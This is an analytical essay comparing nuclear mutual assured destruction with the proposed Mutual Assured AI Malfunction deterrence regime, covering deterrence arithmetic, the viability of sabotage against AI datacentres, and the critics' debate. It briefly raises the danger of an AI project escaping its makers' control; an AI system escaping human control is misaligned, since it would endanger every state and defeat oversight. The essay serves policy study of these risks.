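# Mutual Assured Destruction as a Model for AI Deterrence

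## What mutual assured destruction is and what made it stable

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a full first strike. It is being debated again because some strategists expect advanced AI to shift power between states as abruptly as the atomic bomb did. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, experts and officials regularly turn to the nuclear age for guidance on AI. In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors named a proposed form of AI deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD.

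A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that would survive such an attack and could still do unacceptable damage in return. Deterrence by punishment threatens an adversary with harm that would outweigh the gains of an act even if the act succeeded, for example by aiming missiles at its cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, for example by using interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. MAD is deterrence by punishment, because neither side can stop the other from destroying it and each can only threaten to do the same in return.

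### From averting war to assured destruction

Bernard Brodie (1946) described the idea in *Implications for Military Policy*, before it was called mutual assured destruction. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors, and Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that did have to fear it would gain little by destroying its opponent's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Even the victor would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history. The military had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", which meant guaranteeing the means to retaliate. He added that a good chance of retaliation, or the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack.

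By the late 1950s many people had concluded from this that two nuclear arsenals would deter each other automatically. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic. One commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters able to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater, each bomber had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that can still strike after an attack, rather than the number of weapons held before it.

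Vulnerable forces also create what the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If whichever side strikes first can disarm the other, even a government that does not want war has a reason to strike sooner when it suspects that its rival fears an attack and may strike to prevent it. The rival can reason the same way, and each step gives both sides more reason to be afraid. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first when war looks likely. Secure forces on both sides provide it, because a government that can still retaliate after an attack has no need to strike first. Henry Rowen's introduction to the historical studies in Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004) describes how the United States acted on this from the mid-1950s, dispersing missiles in hardened silos and placing others aboard submarines.

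Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961, made the requirement official. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) defined "assured destruction" as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after a surprise first strike. The aggressor also had to believe that the defender had this ability and the will to use it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, the Pentagon defined unacceptable damage as the loss of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry.

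Budget concerns strongly influenced those percentages. In his "No Cities" speech (1962), McNamara promised to aim at the enemy's military forces and spare civilians, and the Air Force's Strategic Air Command then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles to carry out the plan. William Kaufmann, an aide to McNamara, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that assured destruction was mainly a device "to try to fend off the Air Force", and called it a "white lie". Cities are easier to destroy than silos, so targeting cities justified a much smaller force, and the United States stopped at 1,000 Minutemen.

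Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an opponent of the policy, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" so that the acronym, MAD, would make the policy sound insane. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* dates this to a 1969 *New York Times* article, and *Time*, in *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, also credits Brennan. Charles Fairbanks, in Sokolski's collection, traces the older phrase, "assured destruction", to cost studies by Glen Kent, an Air Force colonel, in 1963 and 1964. Fairbanks calls them RAND studies although Kent was working in the Pentagon, which may be why some accounts credit RAND with the whole expression.

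### The arithmetic of retaliation

A short inequality captures the condition for a second-strike capability:

N × s × r ≥ D

Here N is the number of warheads a state owns before the attack, s the share that survives it, r the share of survivors that reach their targets, and D the number needed for unacceptable damage. In an invented example, a state has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 50. If 80 percent of those get through, 40 reach their targets.

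Whether 40 is enough depends on D, which is a judgment about how an opponent thinks. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) quote the remark in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* but doubt that every leader would agree. Forty warheads are four times as many as Bundy's standard requires, but far fewer than McNamara's requires. According to the State Department note, Pentagon analysts estimated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. If D is about 200, the invented state can reach it by owning 5,000 warheads, or by keeping its 1,000 and raising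 the share that survives from 5 percent to 25 percent.

Protecting weapons is usually a better use of money than buying more of them, since an enemy can answer extra targets with extra missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile costing $16 million might destroy a bomber squadron costing $500 million over five years. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara compared the costs of two missile systems. A thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million over ten years on a land-based Minuteman II and $14.2 million on a Polaris submarine. For a thousand pounds that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

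Each term in the inequality depends on several conditions. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, have the range to reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. The last hurdle changes D. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing the same share would take about 60 if the city had blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. A force that fails at any one hurdle fails altogether. Submarines survive well, for instance, but Wohlstetter worried that orders might not reach them.

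### Why protecting cities looks like a threat

Under MAD, protecting missiles is stabilising but protecting people is not, which strikes most people as perverse. Rowen reduces the doctrine to two rules: aim at people rather than the enemy's weapons, and do not defend against those weapons.

The second rule follows from this arithmetic. Hardening a silo or hiding a submarine raises the owner's own s without reducing the other side's ability to retaliate, but a missile shield over cities lowers the other side's r. Suppose a shield cuts the share of the invented state's warheads that get through from 80 percent to 20. If that state attacks with all 1,000, 200 still arrive and the shield has failed. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 95 percent of them, only 10 of the remaining 50 arrive. Because the shield is useful mainly to a side that strikes first, a cautious rival will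 treat it as preparation for a first strike and build more missiles.

McNamara tried this argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". McNamara made the case publicly that September, saying that a heavy American missile defence system would give the Soviets a strong motive to enlarge their offensive forces and cancel the advantage (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech, he announced a thin defence against China's small missile force and accidental launches.

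The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 severely restricted missile defences in both countries and lasted until President George W. Bush announced American withdrawal in 2001. It was the closest MAD came to being law, but it is weaker evidence that the signatories believed in MAD. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, President Nixon signed because extra missiles could quickly overwhelm the defences of the time. Someone could accept that reasoning and still want defences that worked. Soviet behaviour before the treaty did not fit the theory either. Boylan and colleagues report that Soviet officials treated Sentinel, a planned American system to protect cities, as ordinary prudence. They began to complain when a redesign, Safeguard, shifted the protection to missile silos, which should have reassured them under the logic of assured destruction.

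### The conditions and how far they held

MAD requires several conditions to hold at once. The event that triggers retaliation must be unmistakable. The victim must know who attacked, and must have either warning of the attack or forces that can retaliate without it. Enough weapons must survive, and the damage they do must be close to certain. Both governments must also understand all of this about each other. Brodie and McNamara differed slightly on how certain retaliation had to be. Brodie thought a good chance was enough, while McNamara spoke of "the certainty of suicide".

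Attribution posed the least difficulty. Brodie thought the idea of an anonymous attacker was almost too preposterous to answer, because in a world of two or three great powers everyone would know the main suspect. It was less clear what would trigger a nuclear launch. An attack on American soil would have been a clear trigger, but the United States also threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union was overrunning Western Europe, and Rowen notes that it kept this policy throughout the Cold War. Nobody could say exactly which event in a ground war would lead to a launch. That uncertainty was part of the deterrent, because Soviet leaders had to consider the possibility of a launch that no one had planned. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

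Early warning created a lasting problem, because a government unsure that its forces or chain of command would survive an attack can decide to fire as soon as its sensors report one, before the warheads land. Soviet commanders had serious doubts of this kind, and by the mid-1970s they could launch on warning. Launching on warning saves the missiles but lets a false alarm start a war. Wohlstetter had seen this difficulty in 1958. Bombers can take off on an ambiguous signal and turn back unless they receive a further order, but nobody can reliably recall a missile, so the decision to fire one needs far better evidence and takes longer.

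An American team led by John Hines interviewed 22 senior Soviet military figures between 1989 and 1994, and John Battilega summarises their accounts of Soviet thinking in Sokolski's collection. By the early 1970s these men no longer believed that anyone could win a nuclear war in a meaningful sense. In 1972 the results of a simulated American first strike shocked the Soviet leadership. Yet they never saw mutual vulnerability as something to accept, let alone seek, and nearly all of them believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They recognised that deterrence was to some extent mutual but regarded assured destruction as a theoretical conclusion, because nothing guaranteed that anyone would give the order to retaliate. These are recollections, some made after the Soviet state had gone, and the men contradicted one another on details but mostly agreed on the larger points.

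American practice departed from the doctrine too. "We never targeted cities," General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Planners preferred counterforce, the targeting of the enemy's military forces. As missiles became more accurate, official policy shifted toward it, first under Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1974 and then in President Carter's Directive 59 of 1980. Critics of assured destruction defended counterforce on the grounds that a threat of mutual suicide over Berlin was hard to believe. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) presents the view that an enemy fears ending a war in a worse position more than it fears any fixed number of deaths. Fairbanks concludes that MAD never became American strategy in practice.

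Some later scholars, including Keir Lieber, Daryl Press and Brendan Green, doubt that the superpowers ever accepted MAD. Robert Jervis, by contrast, held that once both rivals have nuclear weapons, contests between them depend less on who has more arms than on who will run the greater risk, and neither can push the other very far on matters such as territory or the survival of its government. Schelling shared this view, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment summarised it in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

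The two camps are partly arguing about different things. War plans and interviews show what governments wanted, but a government can detest its vulnerability and still be vulnerable. In a memorandum to Johnson, McNamara estimated that even if the United States struck first in 1971, Soviet retaliation would kill 28 percent of Americans. On those figures, mutual assured destruction existed whatever either government thought of it.

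The sceptics' stronger evidence comes from submarine tracking. Harvey Sapolsky argues in Sokolski's collection that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines so well from the early 1960s that it held the Soviet second strike continually at risk, and that the accurate Trident missile later made a disarming first strike at least conceivable. Winter-Levy grants that the tracking was good for a time. But an attacker has to find every submarine, silo and mobile launcher at the same moment, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The Soviet Union also narrowed the US advantage in the 1980s by deploying quieter submarines in substantial numbers and keeping them in protected waters near home.

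## How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction copies the nuclear model

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the March 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes MAIM as the condition in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Although the name alludes to MAD, Hendrycks said in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) that "this isn't just a repeat of nuclear history".

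### Why states would hold back

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if only one state had it, that state might gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete military dominance, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. In the interview, Hendrycks said that if a company with about 200 researchers built an AI that could do their work, then ran 100,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed, a superintelligence might follow within about a year.

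A project that its makers failed to control would also endanger every other state. Hendrycks noted that three of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, think this could happen. A rival government does not need to predict whether the project will succeed or run out of control, because the rival's survival is at risk either way.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. They could carry out the threat because leading AI projects depend on large datacentres, which are much easier to disrupt than to protect. A government that understands this will expect any such project of its own to fail, and so will not start one. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, whereas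 MAD deters by threatening retaliation.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), points out that the 2025 paper makes both a prediction and a recommendation. It predicts that states will restrain one another in this way, and it recommends that they try to make the arrangement stable because it is the safest path available. Readers have sometimes confused the two when criticizing the paper.

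The paper says MAIM is already the default condition, since the great powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks was more careful in the interview. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and doubted that China was thinking about the idea. Both statements can be true, because datacentres can be vulnerable whatever governments think, as cities were under MAD, but the threat of sabotage can't deter governments that haven't thought of it. The paper allows for this by saying that MAD and MAIM will both describe relations between the superpowers once MAIM is common knowledge. MAIM is supposed to leave MAD in place and add a second shared vulnerability.

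### What the proposal borrows

A diagram in the paper compares MAD with MAIM and labels both end states "stable". In MAIM, a bid for AI dominance replaces the first strike, and sabotage replaces nuclear retaliation. The unqualified label is optimistic, because MAD's stability was never automatic, as Wohlstetter had warned, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect MAIM's to be either. Most of the other ideas they borrow are Cold War measures that they hope would stabilize MAIM in the same way.

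Mutual Assured AI Malfunction borrows the escalation ladder, which Herman Kahn and other nuclear strategists used to lay out the steps between a crisis and all-out war. The AI version has five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacentres, and hostilities that reach beyond AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether it is covert sabotage or a missile strike. It recommends that governments make the rungs clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks thinks physical strikes would be unnecessary if states prepared less violent means. Delaney's list goes up to the use of nuclear weapons, with each step much less likely than the one below it.

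Mutual Assured AI Malfunction includes an understanding that rivals will not fortify their datacentres against each other. This understanding is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers open to retaliation by limiting missile defences.

MAIM's advice to build large datacentres in remote places comes from "city avoidance", which in the nuclear age meant keeping military targets away from the population, or aiming at bases and sparing cities. A strike on a remote datacentre would kill fewer people and would be less likely to set off a wider war. City avoidance is a slightly odd fit for a theory named after MAD, since it belongs with McNamara's "No Cities" speech and later counterforce plans. But it makes sense here because MAIM threatens the AI project itself, and endangering civilians would add nothing to that threat.

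The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military preparations. Hendrycks and his co-authors want something similar for AI, so that a state can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that serves ordinary customers, and leave the latter alone. Hendrycks also argued in the interview that security tight enough to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away staff and make relations less stable. Open Skies is a weaker precedent than it looks, though, because governments signed it in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. It is better evidence of what states will accept once a rivalry has eased than of how they get through one.

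### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

All of this depends on the claim that superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly. Gaining one against a nuclear-armed rival would end MAD. Hendrycks suggested, for example, that AI might detect submarines underwater, locate mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works.

In the inequality for a second-strike capability, N × s × r ≥ D, finding hidden weapons lowers s, the share that survives, and missile defence lowers r, the share of survivors that gets through. The two effects multiply. If better tracking let an attacker destroy 99 percent of the invented state's 1,000 warheads instead of 95 percent, ten would survive. If a shield then let through only 20 percent of those, two would arrive, far fewer than Bundy's ten.

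In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that human analysts would miss. Mobile launchers, which Russia and China move between hiding places, look easier to find. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can review, and AI already sorts through such data well. An attacker who cannot pinpoint a launcher has to bombard the whole area where it might be, so narrowing that area also reduces the number of warheads needed.

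A state might also try to disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks were the most plausible way for AI to help with this, and the hardest to assess. They would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation after the loss of its leaders.

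The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI will produce either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2025 paper on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as an example of the belief that advanced AI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution. His main argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together the first time, against an enemy trying to stop them, and even a very capable AI would have no real data from which to calculate the odds.

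Preventing retaliation is demanding because the attacker must destroy every target that could strike back. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target it rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that something survives to retaliate. The attacker would also have to know that the true figure was 99.9 percent.

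A state can also make its nuclear forces harder to destroy or intercept, for example by adding decoys. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Missiles that change course at random are hard to intercept because no computer can predict random turns it has no information about. A state facing a perfect missile shield could also deliver its bombs some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. A shield would also be expensive. Winter-Levy cited a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

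Fearon partly answers the objection that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of. He grants that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat his argument. But if AI may do anything that physics permits, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. He adds that a race would then make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. That assumption would justify attacking every advanced AI project, while MAIM depends on distinguishing acceptable projects from dangerous ones.

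AI could also help hide weapons. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, expects it to speed up the old contest between hiding weapons and finding them without settling it. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and a state could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. Any lead might be brief and hard to measure at the time. He thinks uncertainty about the nuclear balance may discourage a first strike, but may also push states into an arms race and more aggressive spying.

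Pimpale (2026) makes the best opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large AI lead might then build an interceptor for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. It could also afford radar satellites covering every ocean, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The countermeasures Fearon relies on would still exist, but the weaker side might run out of money for them first.

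It is less clear how far costs would fall. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI eliminated both expenses, the companies would still spend the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production and materials, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI must also make factories and components far cheaper. Pimpale argues that it will, because much of a component's price comes from design and testing, but this part of the forecast is less certain.

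Speed matters as much as cost. Winter-Levy compared how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, it faces a "window of vulnerability". Rivals would see new satellites and ocean sensors and have time to respond, but they might see no sign of better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Even then, Winter-Levy thought, a president would hesitate to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a system nobody could test.

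Experts also disagree about how complete a strike would have to be, which is a disagreement about D. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, AI could weaken MAD well before it made a disarming strike certain.

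Fearon's side has the stronger case for the near future, when both rivals can see most changes coming and respond to them. Its case is weaker if one rival gains a sudden and lasting lead, the scenario that Pimpale describes and that also worries Hendrycks.

### What this does to the motive for sabotage

A state has less reason to attack a rival's AI project if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not face a strategic monopoly, however far behind it has fallen. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot force it to do much against its will. Attacking another nuclear power's datacentres could start the war that both sides have avoided. A government whose own deterrent is intact would be risking that war to prevent something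 it could tolerate.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) If deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world", but it might win proxy wars almost at will, because nuclear threats are not believable when the stakes are lower. If the United States lost the race, it could probably still protect its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. Losses like that might justify spying and perhaps some covert sabotage, but hardly the upper rungs of the escalation ladder.

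If nuclear deterrence does not survive, Goldstein and Salib expect grave danger whoever wins. Governments that feared losing their arsenals might give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that fire automatically. Pimpale adds that they could also sabotage the leader's AI training before the lead becomes too large. In that case, MAIM would serve to protect MAD. MAIM's threat is most believable when nuclear deterrence is in trouble, so the two may be less independent than the 2025 paper suggests when it describes an added vulnerability.

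Some nuclear states would be in more danger than others. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that China could probably protect its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear states are even more exposed. Delaney likewise thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project. Most discussion of MAIM concerns the United States and China, so it may leave out the governments with the strongest motive to attack.

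A surviving deterrent also does not protect against an AI that escapes human control. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. A government that feared this danger could still want to stop a rival's project, but would have the same reason to stop its own.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States ahead in AI and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment. If it does, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down if that happens. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and the result depends heavily on the nuclear question, which is Delaney's main reason for doubting that China will expect to be disempowered.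 Someone persuaded by Fearon might halve the 70 percent, which would lower the overall figure to about 13 percent.

Delaney's first estimate concerns what China expects, and China could be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A preventive attack, one meant to forestall a future shift in power, depends on what leaders believe about the future. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government may attack because it thinks its rival will soon be able to carry one out. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell the military potential of its AI. He doubts that Washington could do much to prevent overselling, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors and are heard more widely than the government.

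False beliefs can also prevent an attack. Mueller writes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AI built by a private company. In either case, they would see little reason to threaten sabotage, even if the danger to them was real.

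## Retaliation versus sabotage: why AI projects have no second strike

MAD deters a nuclear attack by guaranteeing retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, and possibly before the rival has harmed anyone. The saboteur has a deadline, because a rival that already has superintelligence may be able to use it to block the attack. A government with missile submarines can absorb a first strike and take its time responding, because the submarines will survive.

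An AI project also has no second strike of its own, because a wrecked datacentre can't be used to retaliate. Retaliation has to come from other forces, such as cyber units, conventional missiles or nuclear weapons. Threatening the attacker's own AI project may not deter much either. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a state losing the AI race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen".

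### Does MAIM turn MAD upside down?

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In this account, peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a first strike, whereas MAIM would make such strikes a standing policy.

The charge is a little too strong, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the bid for dominance as the first strike and sabotage as the response. But unlike a missile launch, which is an attack regardless of what anyone believes about it, a training run is dangerous only if certain forecasts are right, so the saboteur has to act on those forecasts.

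A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, forestalls an attack believed to be imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By that definition, both cases look more like prevention. The label matters because, as Mueller notes, preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that other states could consider a bid for total dominance an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. That argument is strongest for a government already sure what the project will lead to.

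The proposal's wording varies on whether states would carry out sabotage or only threaten it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the summary that accompanied the launch, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The paper's summary says that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the authors' launch-week article in TIME, also speaks of threats. But the paper also says, in a passage Mazarr quotes, that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". A successful threat makes an attack unnecessary, so if states have to carry out the sabotage, deterrence has failed, even if the sabotage succeeds.

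Hendrycks and Khoja consider most objections of this kind irrelevant. They describe the parallel with MAD as "pedagogical" and say that the argument rests on features of AI. MAIM doesn't require retaliation, because rivals disrupt a project when they judge it an imminent threat. It doesn't require attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. It has to last only "for some years", until states can agree on something easier to verify. They add that MAD survived even though its assumptions were often under strain, a claim that fits the record of Soviet and American planning.

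Deterrence by denial is a good answer to the complaint that AI projects lack a second strike. It also raises the standard for sabotage, because the threat deters only if the sabotage is likely to happen and likely to work.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that maiming attacks are likely, because a rival could deter them. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to cripple an American datacentre would have to consider that, and a missile strike would be riskier still. It might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI as normal business, so they would see bombing a datacentre to stop it as an outrage.

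On the second point, Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their answer to the first point is weaker. To show that deterrence can work without exact red lines, they observe that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks and that no rival has taken down the power grid. If that threat protects the grid, a similar one could protect datacentres.

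Mueller says that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that a state might hide a cyberattack or an act of sabotage and would then have little reason to fear retaliation. However, attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are therefore the most credible but the least likely to stop a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage meant only to stop a training run works even if no one knows who did it. But they also want states to use limited sabotage to signal growing alarm, so that a rival can back down before anything worse happens. This works only if the rival knows it was sabotaged and by whom. If its engineers take the damage for a software fault, its government learns nothing, and if investigators blame the wrong country, the warning may start a conflict with that country. Wildeford and Delaney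 think advanced AI will make such mistakes more likely, because it could imitate another state's coding style and methods.

### Stopping a project or slowing it down

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

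David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks sabotage would only delay an AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines each method. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could go back to a copy saved before the damage. Hardware is harder to replace, but it is also hard to destroy in bulk. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is spread over many sites, varies between them, and belongs to several companies, and operators who detect an attack can turn off the power.

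Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments involved. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis never saw espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in these games, though he calls this a limited sample. The result also depends on what the designers assumed about sabotage, so it is weaker evidence than Stuxnet.

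*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* presents a quantitative model of physical strikes on computing hardware. In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's current computing power makes surprisingly little difference, because so much new hardware is on the way. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and the total doubles every year. A strike destroys 90 units but leaves the chip supply intact. The country still receives 100 new units in the first year and 200 in the second, so after two years it has 310 units instead of 400 and is less than five months behind schedule.

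Attacks on chip factories cause a much longer delay, because there are few factories and most of the hardware has not been made yet. But they work best early, when there is little evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence. By the time the evidence is strong, the target country may already have installed most of the chips it needs. It can also give nearly all its surviving hardware to its leading AI company, which in the model almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on datacentres and factories. After a weak attack, that company might end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

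The essay estimates that an attack would cause an overall delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if it comes in the last year before superintelligence. Repeated strikes on each new datacentre would cause a longer delay but would require a continuing war. These figures depend on forecasts of chip production and on the assumption that AI will rapidly improve its own software. They cover only attacks on hardware, not on researchers or electricity supplies.

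Estimates of the number of targets vary. Mazarr, repeating an argument he made with Mueller and Iskander Rehman in 2025, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* counts several dozen, but includes only computing clusters and the chip supply chain. Striking even several dozen would require a major bombing campaign against a nuclear power. The essay considers this very difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them.

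Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, so a delay of a few years is not obviously a failure by their standard. They also argue that threats of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened to sabotage projects that used the most dangerous ones. But a state that expects only a delay may accept it. Its rivals would then have to carry out the attacks, and they would gain a few years of open hostility, when agreements on AI would be hardest to reach.

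### How reliable would sabotage have to be?

A short calculation shows how much depends on the difference between delay and denial. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops a project, G the gain if the project succeeds, and C the loss if sabotage stops it. If staying out of the race counts as zero, the expected value of racing is (1 − p) × G − p × C. Racing therefore pays whenever

p < G / (G + C)

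Suppose, for illustration, that a successful project gains 100 and a stopped one loses 10. The chance of being stopped must then exceed 91 percent before the expected payoff from racing turns negative. If a stopped project loses 100 instead, the chance only has to exceed 50 percent.

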